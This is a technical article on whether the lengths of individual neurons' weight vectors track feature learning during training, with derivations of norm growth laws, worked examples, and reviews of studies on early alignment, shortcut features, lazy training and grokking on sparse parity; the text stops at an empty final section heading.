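# Weight norms of individual neurons as a measure of feature strength during training

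## The length of a neuron's weight vector and how it is logged

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that multiply signals as they pass from one layer of units to the next. Each unit, or neuron, has its own list of incoming weights, called its weight vector. The length of this vector, or L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Researchers often plot this length for each neuron during training. They tend to interpret a rising curve as a sign that the neuron is learning some property of the data, and a falling one as a sign that the network has stopped using the neuron. The length takes little compute to measure, and requires no test data or guess about what the neuron responds to. Whether the usual interpretation is right is harder to establish, and depends a good deal on what one means by the "strength" of what the neuron has learned.

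### The network and its norms

The simplest network with all the relevant parts has one hidden layer:

$$f(x)=\sum_j a_j\,\mathrm{relu}(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

Neuron $j$ takes the dot product of the input $x$ with its incoming weight vector $w_j$, adds a bias $b_j$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It multiplies the result by its outgoing weight $a_j$, and the network sums these contributions over all neurons. If the network has several outputs, $a_j$ is a vector with one entry for each. The incoming norm is $\|w_j\|$, and the outgoing norm is $\|a_j\|$, or $|a_j|$ when there is one output. Many analyses use the product of the two norms.

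A neuron with $w=(3,4)$, $b=0$ and $a=-2$ has an incoming norm of $\sqrt{9+16}=5$ and an outgoing norm of 2, so the product of its norms is 10. On any input of length 1, this neuron can change the output by at most 10. It reaches that maximum on the input $(0.6, 0.8)$, which points in the same direction as $w$. On $(0.8, -0.6)$, also of length 1, the dot product is zero and the neuron contributes nothing. The norms therefore limit how much a neuron can change the output, but the actual change also depends on the data.

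If the same neuron also has a bias of 12, and the bias counts as one more incoming weight, the incoming norm becomes $\sqrt{9+16+144}=13$ and the product becomes 26. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, count the bias this way for the network above with a single number as input, and call the product the neuron's amplitude. This makes sense because doubling $w$ and $b$ together doubles the relu's output, so the length of the combined vector factors out and leaves only a direction.

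The same definitions apply to larger networks. In the feed-forward layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, a neuron's incoming weights are a row of one matrix and its outgoing weights are a column of the next. GPT2-medium, a language model studied closely in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), has 98,304 such neurons. In a convolutional image network, the incoming weights form a block with a width, a height and a number of input channels, as *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) describes. Their norm is the length of that block flattened into one vector.

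### Three meanings of feature strength

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its weights or its activations (its neurons' outputs for a given input). Sometimes one neuron matches one feature. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that fires almost exactly when the previous token, or piece of text, contains a comma. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a human (discussed in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* by Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A weight norm is a property of a neuron, so attributing it to a feature requires further argument.

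"Feature strength" can mean that the network represents the feature at all, how accurately a simple classifier, called a probe, recovers the feature from the activations (decodability), or how much the output changes when someone alters or removes the feature (effect). Published definitions of a feature differ on which of these they require. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it, whereas Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, do not require a feature's representation to have any effect on behaviour.

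*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a tiny network in which one neuron encodes a sum that has no effect on the output. The network takes three digits $i$, $j$ and $k$ and has three hidden neurons without relu. Their incoming weights are $(1,1,0)$, $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and their outgoing weights are 0, 1 and 0. The first neuron holds exactly $i+j$, so a probe can read that sum without error, but its outgoing weight of 0 means nothing downstream uses it. Its incoming norm is $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, compared with 1.73 for the second neuron, which is the only one that affects the output. Logging only incoming norms would therefore make the first neuron look almost as strong as the second. Multiplying each neuron's incoming norm by its outgoing weight gives 0, 1.73 and 0.

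Decodability and causal effect also differ in trained networks, in both directions. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects, then copied activations from a picture with two objects into the model's run on a picture with one. In the middle layers, copying the activation at an object that appears in both pictures changed the answer from one to two, although probes recovered the count only poorly from such positions. The middle layers therefore represented something about the count despite its weak decodability. In the final layers, probes read the count there with over 90% accuracy, but copying no longer changed the answer. Features that a probe relies on can also affect the model's answers, but less than features important to both. In a model that judged statements true or false, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports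 that removing features important to both the probe and the model flipped 13 to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for an equal number of features important to the probe alone and 1% for random ones.

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output an easy feature (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four inputs is odd). Before any training, a probe could decode the easy feature from the network with at least 98% accuracy, so high decodability need not reflect learning. After training, the network computed both features perfectly, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in its activations, and that share kept growing long after the network had learned the feature. Lampinen and colleagues call this share of variation the feature's "strength", which is different from both probe accuracy and the feature's effect on the output.

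### Keeping the log

Incoming weights are the common choice, but it is safer to log the length of the outgoing weights as well. A ReLU neuron can make the same contribution with longer incoming weights and shorter outgoing ones, or the reverse, and Wang (2026) uses this freedom in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*. The two lengths can also change at different times. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that in a language model with 30 million parameters, the units that ended nearly unused lost their outgoing weights first, so a log of incoming norms alone would have dated their decline too late. Including the bias or leaving it out matters less than doing the same thing throughout.

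One can compute any of these norms after training from a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at different training steps. Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss important changes. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, trained six neurons from extremely small weights, and the first to fit any data did so at around epoch 507,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Logging the norms directly during training allows much more frequent readings because they take up little storage. For GPT2-medium, one norm per neuron in single precision takes about 400 kilobytes per reading.

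Raw norms are hard to compare across layers, so the third step divides each norm by its value at initialization. If a neuron starts with $n$ independent weights of mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected sum of their squares is $n\sigma^2$, and the starting norm is about $\sigma\sqrt n$. By default, the PyTorch software library draws each incoming weight uniformly between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, which gives $\sigma=1/\sqrt{3n}$ and a starting norm near 0.58 for any number of inputs. For normally distributed weights, the scatter around $\sigma\sqrt n$ is roughly one part in $\sqrt{2n}$, or 2.5% for 784 inputs. The scatter is large with only two or three weights, so it is better to divide by the neuron's own recorded starting norm. Even that ratio can mislead if a neuron has a single outgoing weight that starts near zero, because the ratio then becomes very large even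 if the weight grows only a little.

*Building effective deep neural network architectures one feature at a time* (2017) proposed measuring how far a feature's weights had moved from their initial values, on the hypothesis that neither their absolute size nor their change between successive readings adequately indicated importance. For trained models whose initial weights were not saved, Gurnee and colleagues ranked each neuron by percentile within its layer, using the sum of its squared incoming and outgoing norms. Percentiles allow comparison between models but hide any growth that all the neurons share.

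The last step is to plot the norms, with one line per neuron and a logarithmic vertical axis, on which doubling and halving cover equal distances. Town and colleagues plotted their six neurons on both linear and logarithmic axes. On the linear axis, the norms appear flat at zero until they rise sharply, each at a different time. The logarithmic axis shows that the neurons that looked dormant were growing exponentially the whole time, and that their growth slowed each time another neuron fitted data they shared.

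A logarithmic axis also makes inactive neurons easy to recognise. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Xu and colleagues show that when a neuron is inactive on every training input, nothing else changes its incoming weights, so under gradient flow (gradient descent in the limit of very small steps) their norm falls as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. This appears on the plot as a straight line with a known slope. If the norm falls at some other rate, the neuron is still receiving a gradient.

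### Why the average is not enough

Large training runs rarely keep norms for individual neurons. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents an auditable training run, logged parameter norms every 100 steps for about 81,000 steps, but presents them by layer or pooled across layers. The metrics listed in *The Order Is The Message* (2026) likewise cover each layer, the mean over layers and the whole model. A layer's norm is usually the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. This equals the square root of the sum of its squared neuron norms.

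Suppose a layer has 100 neurons, each with an incoming norm of 1. Ten of them grow and ninety shrink to half their length:

| State of the layer | Mean norm | Median norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: all 100 at 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 grow to 5.5, 90 shrink to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 18.0 |
| 10 grow to 2.78, 90 shrink to 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 10.0 |

In the middle row, the mean is unchanged, although every neuron's norm has changed by a factor of two or more. In the bottom row, the Frobenius norm stays flat while the mean drops by more than a quarter. The Frobenius norm squares the lengths, which gives long vectors extra weight, so it and the mean can even move in opposite directions. A layer's curve can therefore plateau, as *OPEN-1B* reports for some attention matrices after 120 to 180 billion tokens, while the norms of the matrix's individual rows still change a lot.

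### The usual reading, and an early plot

The hypothesis to test is that a growing weight norm means a neuron is learning a feature, and a shrinking norm means the network has stopped using it. The usual argument for this is that weight decay continually shrinks the weights, so a neuron's norm stays large only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it. Gurnee and colleagues found that "universal" neurons, which respond to the same inputs in models trained from different random starts, typically have large norms, "implying they are important because the model was trained with weight decay". A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), found that removing such neurons made the models' predictions significantly worse. These findings link large norms to universality and universality to effect on the output, but neither compares a neuron's norm with that same neuron's effect or measures decodability.

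Gabella (2019) plotted an early set of per-neuron curves in *Topology of Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons trained to recognise handwritten digits. Gabella recorded every neuron's incoming weights at regular intervals, mainly to study the shape of the paths they traced, and also plotted their norms for each layer above a plot of the network's accuracy. The weights started with a standard deviation of $10^{-6}$, so a neuron in the first hidden layer, which had 784 pixels as input, began with a norm of about $2.8\times10^{-5}$. This was so small that any learning had to increase the norm.

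For the first 27 epochs the network put every image in the same class, and accuracy stayed at 10%, or chance. Around epoch 28 the weights of the ten output neurons separated, norms in the first hidden layer rose sharply, and accuracy jumped to about 40%. Accuracy inflected again at epoch 45, when the first-layer neurons spread out in different directions, and at epoch 56, when the second-layer neurons did. The joint rise in first-layer norms and accuracy is expected under the usual interpretation.

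The second hidden layer fits this pattern less well. Its norms grew steadily through the 27 epochs before accuracy began to improve. This growth may have contributed to the later improvement, but we can't tell from the plot. At about the time of the first jump in accuracy, the layer's neurons split into two groups, and the weight vectors in one group moved back through the origin and out the other side. Because these vectors shrank before growing again, the neurons appear on a norm curve to fade and then recover, when in fact their weights were changing sign just as the network began to tell digits apart.

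## Why a neuron's norm grows when it learns a feature

In Gabella's digit network, the first-layer norms rose at the same time as accuracy. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, a short calculus derivation shows why the two often rise together and when they don't.

### The growth law

Suppose gradient flow trains the network on $n$ examples $(x_k,y_k)$ to minimise half the mean squared error, and count each bias as one more incoming weight. The error that remains on example $k$ is $r_k=y_k-f(x_k)$. A neuron receives a gradient only from examples that activate it, so the data affect neuron $j$ through a single vector:

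$$D_j=\frac1n\sum_{k:\,w_j\cdot x_k>0} r_k\,x_k$$

This is the average of the inputs that activate the neuron, each weighted by its remaining error, with zeros for the inputs that don't. Using a dot for the rate of change over time, gradient flow gives

$$\dot w_j=a_jD_j,\qquad \dot a_j=w_j\cdot D_j$$

Multiplying the first equation by $2w_j$ and the second by $2a_j$ gives the rates at which the two squared norms change, and they are equal:

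$$\frac{d}{dt}\|w_j\|^2=\frac{d}{dt}a_j^2=2a_j\,(w_j\cdot D_j)$$

The quantity $a_j(w_j\cdot D_j)$ is the neuron's contribution to the output multiplied by the remaining error, averaged over the examples. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) calls this average the neuron's utility. Both of the neuron's norms grow if it moves the output towards the targets on average. They shrink, even without weight decay, if it moves the output away, for instance because other neurons have already overshot the targets.

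Because the squared norms change at the same rate, the difference $a_j^2-\|w_j\|^2$ stays constant. Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, derived this conservation law for the network above. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, then proved it for every hidden neuron of a fully connected network of any depth, trained with any differentiable loss. Their proof covers networks with ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative inputs instead of removing them) or no nonlinearity. In convolutional networks, where neurons share weights, they proved that the difference between the squared norms of whole layers stays constant.

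The law makes an incoming-norm curve hard to interpret when the two norms start far apart. If a neuron starts with an incoming norm of 0.58 and an outgoing weight of zero, its incoming norm will have risen by only 1.5%, to 0.589, when the outgoing weight reaches 0.1. Over the same period, the neuron's contribution on an input of length 1 goes from zero to as much as 0.059.

Real training takes finite steps, so it conserves $\|w_j\|^2-a_j^2$ only approximately. A gradient step of size $\epsilon$ changes this difference by $\epsilon^2\left(a_j^2\|D_j\|^2-(w_j\cdot D_j)^2\right)$, which is small when $\epsilon$ is small. When Du and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent to factor a matrix into two smaller ones, the ratio of the factors' norms stayed constant throughout.

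The equations become simpler if the neuron starts balanced, with $|a_j|=\|w_j\|$, because the conservation law keeps it balanced. Let $\theta_j$ be the angle between $w_j$ and $D_j$, or between $w_j$ and $-D_j$ if the outgoing weight is negative. Then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\|w_j\|=\|D_j\|\cos\theta_j$$

As long as the right-hand side stays constant, the norm grows exponentially, so it plots as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. The slope depends on how much error remains on the examples that activate the neuron and how closely the neuron's weights point towards that error.

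### Directions turn before norms take off

The same equations give the speed at which the neuron turns:

$$\dot\theta_j=-\|D_j\|\sin\theta_j$$

A very short weight vector turns as fast as a long one, so its initial norm doesn't affect how long it takes to align with the feature. The initial norm does affect how long the vector takes to reach a norm of 1.

Suppose a balanced neuron starts with norm 0.001, pointing 80 degrees away from a fixed $D$ of length 1, and the same examples activate it throughout. After 3 units of time, the angle is below 5 degrees but the norm is only 0.012. On an input of length 1, the neuron contributes at most 0.00014 to the output, so the loss has hardly changed. The norm takes another 4.4 units to reach 1. Most of its growth therefore happens after the neuron has nearly settled into the direction that determines what it responds to.

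Maennel and colleagues saw this order in experiments with one-dimensional inputs. The points where the ReLUs switch on moved and lined up while the loss stayed roughly constant, and the loss fell only afterwards. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023) reports the same sequence for 50 neurons and two-dimensional inputs. The weight vectors, except those of neurons that no example activated, first gathered around two directions while their norms were small. They then grew, and the loss dropped sharply twice.

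Maennel and colleagues divided the space of weight vectors into sectors, so that neurons in the same sector are activated by the same examples and have the same $D$. In the limit of very small starting weights and learning rates, the neurons end up in a finite set of directions that depends on the data, not on the number of neurons. Neurons with larger $\|D\|$ grow large first. A neuron in a sector where no example activates it has a $D$ of zero and stays small permanently.

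Growth slows as the neuron reduces the error that drives that growth. With one neuron, one input of length 1 and a positive target $y$, the product of the two norms, $p$, follows $\dot p=2p(y-p)$ once the neuron is aligned. The product therefore rises along an S-shaped curve and levels off at $p=y$, where both norms equal $\sqrt y$.

Norms can also stop growing while errors remain. $D$ is a sum, so large positive and negative errors can cancel. *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword* (2024) gives a general proof of early alignment for networks with one hidden layer, and presents a three-point dataset on which this alignment makes training fail. The network settles on the least-squares fit, even with infinitely many neurons. On a norm plot, this failure would look like the plateau that follows successful learning.

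### How the starting norm sets the gap between two neurons

Now suppose two balanced neurons have already aligned and have growth rates of 1.0 and 0.8. Both start with norm $\varepsilon$. The faster one reaches 1 at time $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, when the slower one has norm $\varepsilon^{0.2}$:

| Starting norm | Time for the faster neuron to reach 1 | Slower neuron's norm at that time |
|---|---|---|
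| 0.58 | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.06 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 69.1 | 0.000001 |

Each neuron has the same growth rate in every row, but the slower neuron looks almost as strong as the faster one in the first row and completely unused in the last. The first row uses the typical starting norm under PyTorch's defaults. It is only a rough guide, because at that size the neurons already affect the output and their growth rates do not stay constant. Still, it suggests that the norms hide differences between neurons under ordinary initialization and exaggerate them under tiny initialization. The slopes of the norms on a logarithmic axis are more informative than the norms at one checkpoint, because in this example the slopes are 1.0 and 0.8 for any starting norm.

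If the two neurons fit different examples, the slower one also reaches 1 but takes 25% longer. If both respond to the same error and the faster neuron removes it, the slower one stops at 0.25 or 0.06 and stays there unless something such as weight decay shrinks it.

The growth rate also depends on the nonlinearity. Kunin and colleagues show that when a neuron squares its input instead of applying ReLU, its relative growth rate is proportional to its norm, so growth speeds up as the norm increases. With the same ratio between the two neurons' rate constants and a starting norm of 0.001, the slower neuron would reach only 0.005 by the time the faster one reached 1, compared with 0.25 for ReLU.

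Kunin and colleagues turned this race into an algorithm that treats each neuron as either dormant or active. Dormant neurons change direction to increase their utility, and the algorithm adds up each one's utility over time. When a neuron's total reaches a threshold set by its starting norm, it becomes active, and all the active neurons then adjust together to reduce the loss. The dormant neurons then respond to the error that remains. An active neuron can become dormant again if training carries its weights back towards zero. The algorithm matched the timing and size of the drops in loss across several architectures. It predicts that networks trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) learn wave-like features in order of coefficient size, largest first. The proof that the algorithm agrees with gradient flow as the starting weights shrink to zero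 covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights that multiply together.

### One neuron at a time

Town and colleagues proved that ReLU networks learn in this stepwise way under strict conditions. The inputs have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular, the loss is squared error, the neurons have no biases and start exactly balanced, and the width is at least of the order of $\log n$ but far below exponential in $n$. As the starting weights shrink to zero, training becomes a series of jumps. In each jump, a single neuron grows from nearly zero to its final size, fits all the remaining examples it can, and then stops moving. In their run with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss fell at times their algorithm had predicted from the data and starting weights alone.

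In this setting, each neuron's growth rate $\|D_j\|$ is the square root of the sum of squared targets over the examples it can still fit, divided by $n$. If all targets equal 1, a neuron with 16 such examples grows twice as fast as a neuron with 4. If each fits all of its own examples, the norms end at 2 and about 1.41. Both neurons add exactly 1 to the output on each of their examples, so the difference in norm reflects how many examples each one fits.

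The theorem also shows that a neuron's norm can grow rapidly because the neuron has memorised an arbitrary group of examples, even if it has found nothing meaningful in the data. In this setting, a neuron that becomes inactive on an example stays inactive on it, so the random starting weights determine which examples the neuron can ever fit. The targets can be almost any nonzero numbers, including random ones.

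Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, studied a case where the data do contain distinct features. The target is a weighted sum of functions, each depending on the input along one of several perpendicular directions. The inputs are random Gaussian vectors, with a new one at each step. The nonlinearity gives the same value for $z$ and $-z$, and has no linear or quadratic part in the expansion they use. Each neuron's outgoing weight always equals its squared norm. Under these assumptions, a neuron that learns a direction ends with a squared norm very close to that direction's coefficient in the target, while the norms of neurons that learn nothing stay below a very small bound. The usual interpretation of norm curves therefore works very well here, because a large norm shows both that a neuron has learned a feature and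 how much that feature matters to the output.

Even so, the norm is a poor early indicator of learning in this setting. A randomly oriented neuron receives almost no signal, and its norm does not grow until its direction is nearly right. For the simplest such nonlinearity, the squared cosine between the neuron and its target direction follows $1/(1/c_0-8at)$ early on, where $c_0$ is its starting value and $a$ is the coefficient. If $c_0=0.001$ and $a=1$, the neuron takes about 125 units of time to find the target direction. After 90% of that time, the squared cosine is only 0.01, and the neuron has turned from about 88 to 84 degrees away from the target. The alignment and the norm then both rise rapidly.

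Sudden jumps in individual norms may not be visible in the loss when a network learns many features. Ren and colleagues show that if the $p$-th largest coefficient is proportional to $p^{-\beta}$, the network learns the corresponding direction at a time roughly proportional to $p^{\beta}$. With $\beta=0.8$, the tenth direction takes about six times as long to learn as the first, and the hundredth about forty times. The sudden drops in loss from learning each direction add up to a smooth curve, so the loss can decline gradually while individual norms jump sharply.

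For deeper networks, the proofs cover less of training. A network on a plateau in the loss is often near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss could still fall in some directions. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, analysed saddle points at which some neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights while others are already in use. They proved that if training starts close enough to such a point, the small weights stay small for a long time while their directions converge. After the network escapes, it moves close to another saddle point with more neurons in use, but this is an empirical observation rather than a proven result.

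Kumar and Haupt based a training method on this pattern. It begins with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds a neuron with calculated starting weights, and repeats. A network can learn this way, but that doesn't mean ordinary training does the same thing. Maennel and colleagues compared ordinary training on handwritten digits with a method that brought neurons into training one at a time. Accuracy on new digits was very similar when there were many training examples, but clearly different when there were fewer. They took this gap as a sign that the idealised theory misses some of what gradient descent does.

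### When the wrong feature grows first

A neuron grows in response to whatever reduces the error fastest, which may not be the feature the designer wanted. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, examined this with inputs of $d$ entries, each $+1$ or $-1$. The correct label is the XOR of the first two entries, meaning it depends on whether they differ. The third entry is a spurious feature, because it is unrelated to this rule but matches the label in most of the training examples, a fraction $1-\lambda$.

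The spurious feature has an advantage because it predicts the label by itself, while the first two entries predict it only together. Early in training, the spurious part of a neuron's weights grows at a rate proportional to $\tfrac12-\lambda$. In some neurons this part starts with the wrong sign for the outgoing weight, so it shrinks to zero and then grows with the opposite sign. The part that computes XOR also grows, but its initial gradient is much smaller. Once the network classifies most examples correctly using the third entry, those examples produce little gradient, and the XOR part almost stops growing.

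The main theorem covers balanced two-layer ReLU networks trained on fresh batches with logistic loss. It requires small starting weights, large batches, and a $\lambda$ that shrinks faster than $1/\log d$, so that exceptions to the shortcut become very rare as $d$ grows. By the end of the training period it covers, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on those where it fails. The same amount of training is enough to learn XOR when the spurious feature is absent. In a simulation with 10 neurons, $d=100$ and $\lambda=0.1$, the spurious part of the weights grew exponentially and then more slowly while the XOR part stayed small, so the neurons' total norms would have looked like successful learning.

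When exceptions are more common, the network can recover. In simulations with larger $\lambda$, the spurious part grew, overshot and began to shrink, and several neurons learned XOR around step 500. The neurons separated into one group that relied on XOR and another that still relied on the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory of this recovery covers only an idealised single neuron. If its XOR part has a norm of 0.01 when the spurious part levels off, their formula implies that XOR takes about five times as long to catch up at $\lambda=0.01$ as at $\lambda=0.25$.

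The parts of the neuron's weight vector are perpendicular, so its squared norm is the sum of their squared lengths. One part can grow while another shrinks, leaving the norm unchanged. Logging the parts separately shows these changes, but requires knowing in advance which directions to look for.

### Learning with almost constant norms

A network can also learn a great deal while its norms hardly change, for example in lazy training, where the weights start so large that tiny adjustments are enough to fit the data. Suppose a balanced neuron already points towards an input of length 1, so that its output on that input is the square of its norm. To raise this output by 1, a neuron with a norm of 0.01 must grow about a hundredfold, while one with a norm of 10 must grow only to about 10.05, a rise of 0.5%. If many neurons share the increase, each one changes even less.

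In lazy training, the hidden neurons respond to nearly the same inputs at the end as at the start, and the network fits the data by slightly adjusting how it combines their responses. The network can therefore still be improving when the norm curve is flat. It may be using features that were decodable before training, like the easy feature in the experiments by Lampinen and colleagues. Town and colleagues describe the lazy regime as unrepresentative of practice, although practical networks do not start from nearly zero weights either.

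A neuron can also learn without much growth by rotating. Its norm grows at a rate proportional to $\cos\theta$, while its direction turns at a rate proportional to $\sin\theta$. A neuron nearly perpendicular to $D$ therefore turns at almost full speed while its norm barely changes. If $D$ keeps its direction, the part of $w$ perpendicular to it stays constant, so turning 30 degrees towards $D$ from nearly perpendicular lengthens $w$ by only about 15%. For a neuron with an initial norm of 1, this turn raises the response to an input of length 1 along $D$ from almost zero to about 0.58. Logging the angle between each neuron's current and initial weights would show this rotation.

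When a layer has many inputs, its weights can become much better aligned with the data while their norm barely grows. In *PLoP*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2025) used Adam to train a three-layer linear network with 100 inputs per layer. The length of each layer's output rose mostly in the first 200 steps, when the loss also fell most. To check whether larger weights were responsible, they also multiplied each weight matrix by random vectors of the same length as the layer's real inputs. The lengths of those outputs did not grow significantly. The expected squared length of such an output is proportional to the matrix's squared Frobenius norm, so these results imply that the norm had hardly grown. The layers' outputs grew because the weights had become aligned with the real inputs.

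A layer's response to an input can grow a lot while its neurons' norms barely change. For example, if a layer has 100 neurons and 100 inputs, and its random weights give each neuron an incoming norm of about 1, then an input of length 1 produces an output with a squared length of about 1. If every neuron then gains an extra 0.2 of weight along that input, with random signs, the squared length of the output rises to about 5. Each neuron's incoming norm rises by only about 2%, to 1.02, which would be easy to miss on a plot of norms.

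Hayou and colleagues also proved that outputs grow roughly quadratically at the start of training in very wide linear networks. Their proof uses a single training example and a simplified version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. Both the theorem and the experiment concern whole weight matrices, so some neurons' norms may have grown while others shrank. Neither includes ReLU, which can change which neurons respond to an input as the weights change direction.

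## Selective growth and decay of neurons in grokking experiments

Grokking is a jump in test accuracy long after a network has fitted its training data. For example, Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained a small network to add numbers modulo 97, using 20% of the possible pairs as training data. The network answered all of these pairs correctly by step 1,000 but did not reach 99% accuracy on the other pairs until step 33,000. Weight decay can explain at least part of this later improvement, because it keeps changing the weights after the network has fitted the data. The large errors that make neurons grow early in training cannot explain it, because the training errors were tiny throughout the delay.

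### How weight decay makes neurons compete

Weight decay gradually shrinks the neurons that grew too slowly to help fit an error, which would otherwise keep their length. If decay of strength $\lambda$ acts on all the weights, the growth law for a balanced neuron gains one term:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\|w_j\|=\|D_j\|\cos\theta_j-\lambda$$

The neuron now grows only if its growth rate from the gradient exceeds $\lambda$. Early in training the errors are large, so many neurons meet this condition. As the network fits the data, $\|D_j\|$ falls, and a neuron can start to shrink even if its direction has not changed.

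Suppose two aligned neurons have growth rates of 1.0 and 0.8, and both rates fall in proportion as the error they respond to shrinks. The faster neuron levels off when its rate has dropped to $\lambda$. The slower neuron's rate is then $0.8\lambda$, so its norm falls at a net rate of $0.2\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the norm halves about every 350 units of time. The slower neuron eventually disappears, but the faster one still represents the feature. A neuron's norm can therefore fall just because another neuron for the same feature grows slightly faster.

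Weight decay also makes the choice between incoming and outgoing norms less important late in training. The difference between their squares, which would stay constant without decay, shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$, so a neuron still in use after a long run should have nearly equal incoming and outgoing norms.

If weight decay is too strong, even useful neurons cannot grow. Manir and Rupa varied the weight decay in a network with four hidden layers. The average delay before grokking fell from 220,000 steps at a decay of 0.0001 to about 25,000 at 0.001, but at 0.002 the network could not even fit the training data. They did not log individual neurons in these runs, but the results are what one would expect if stronger decay removes unneeded neurons faster, until it exceeds the growth rate of the needed ones.

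### The sparse-parity experiment

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, followed individual neurons through grokking on a task called sparse parity. Each input consists of 40 bits with values of 1 or −1, and the label is the product of three of them. The network has to learn which three out of 9,880 possible sets, and no single bit or pair of bits predicts the label.

The network had one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons and a single output, whose sign was the prediction. It had 42,000 weights and biases for 1,000 training examples, so it could easily memorise them. Merrill and colleagues trained it by stochastic gradient descent on batches of 32 examples, with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay of 0.01. They repeated this with five random seeds, using a new training set each time but the same 100 test inputs.

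The loss was the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y f(x))$, which is zero once the output has the correct sign and a size of at least 1. When every training example has zero loss, the gradient of the loss vanishes and only weight decay acts. All the neurons then shrink until some outputs fall below 1, and the gradient rebuilds the neurons that raise those outputs. At these settings, the usual form of weight decay removes 0.1% of every weight per step. A neuron that receives no gradient therefore loses half its length in about 690 steps, or 22 passes through the training data.

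To find the neurons that controlled the predictions, Merrill and colleagues ranked all 1,000 by the size of their incoming weights. They then looked for the fewest top-ranked neurons that gave the same predictions as the full network on every input in a chosen set. They call these neurons the active subnetwork. Its size fell by orders of magnitude when test accuracy jumped from chance to 100%. It ended with 6 neurons in three of the five runs and 8 in the other two.

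They then traced these neurons back through training and compared the average norms of three groups: the final subnetwork (the "generalizing" group), all other neurons (the "complementary" group), and a random group of the same size as the subnetwork (the "control" group). The averages were similar until slightly before the jump in test accuracy, when the generalizing group's average began to grow rapidly. Plots of individual neurons show that those most active during memorisation grew slightly and then died out, while those in the final subnetwork were inactive during memorisation and grew sharply later. Most of the 1,000 norms fell to nearly zero.

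Merrill and colleagues also tested how often each group, used alone, agreed with the full network on the test inputs. The generalizing group came to match the full network's predictions just as test accuracy jumped, while the complementary group matched them less often than before. They found the same patterns with weight decay ten times weaker, at 0.001, and with four relevant bits instead of three.

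The final sizes may indicate how the network computes parity. Three bits can form eight patterns, so a network can compute parity with eight neurons that each respond to one pattern. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a six-neuron solution, and suggest that the trained networks use some variant of these two. A four-neuron solution also exists, but no run converged to it.

Weight decay does little to favour four neurons over eight, because it penalises total amplitude, not the number of neurons. A neuron's amplitude is the product of its incoming norm, including the bias, and its outgoing norm. For a balanced neuron, this equals half the sum of its squared weights. In one version of the eight-neuron solution, each neuron has weights of ½ or −½ on the three relevant bits, a bias of −½, and an outgoing weight of 1 or −1. Each has an amplitude of 1, so the total is 8, and the output is exactly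 1 or −1 on every input. The four-neuron solution has a total amplitude of 9. The six-neuron solution has a total of about 133 with its published weights, so the trained networks with six neurons probably use a different arrangement.

### What selecting neurons by norm builds in

Merrill and colleagues chose the generalizing neurons by the size of their incoming weights at the end of training, so the group was bound to have a large final norm. Even among 1,000 untrained neurons with PyTorch's default initialization, the six largest norms would be about 20% above average. The group's similarity in norm to other neurons earlier in training is also weak evidence of selective growth by itself, because even if every norm drifted at random, the neurons with the largest final norms would be closer to average the further back one looked.

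Random drift would not explain why the norms separated abruptly just before test accuracy jumped, or why most of the other neurons shrank to nearly zero. The agreement test is further evidence, because the selection rule requires the subnetwork to match the full network's predictions at the end, but does not determine how many neurons it keeps or when those neurons start to match the full network. If the computation were spread over many neurons, the rule would have kept hundreds.

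Ranking neurons by their incoming weights can also miss important ones. One neuron in the four-neuron solution has a bias but no incoming weights, and adds a constant to the output. The solution fails without this neuron, but the rule would remove it first unless the ranking included the bias. A better check would select neurons without using their norms, for example by how much the output changes when each is removed, or by how much of their incoming weight falls on the three relevant bits. If the norms of neurons chosen this way also rose just before the jump, selection by norm could not explain the rise.

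### Testing whether growth causes the jump

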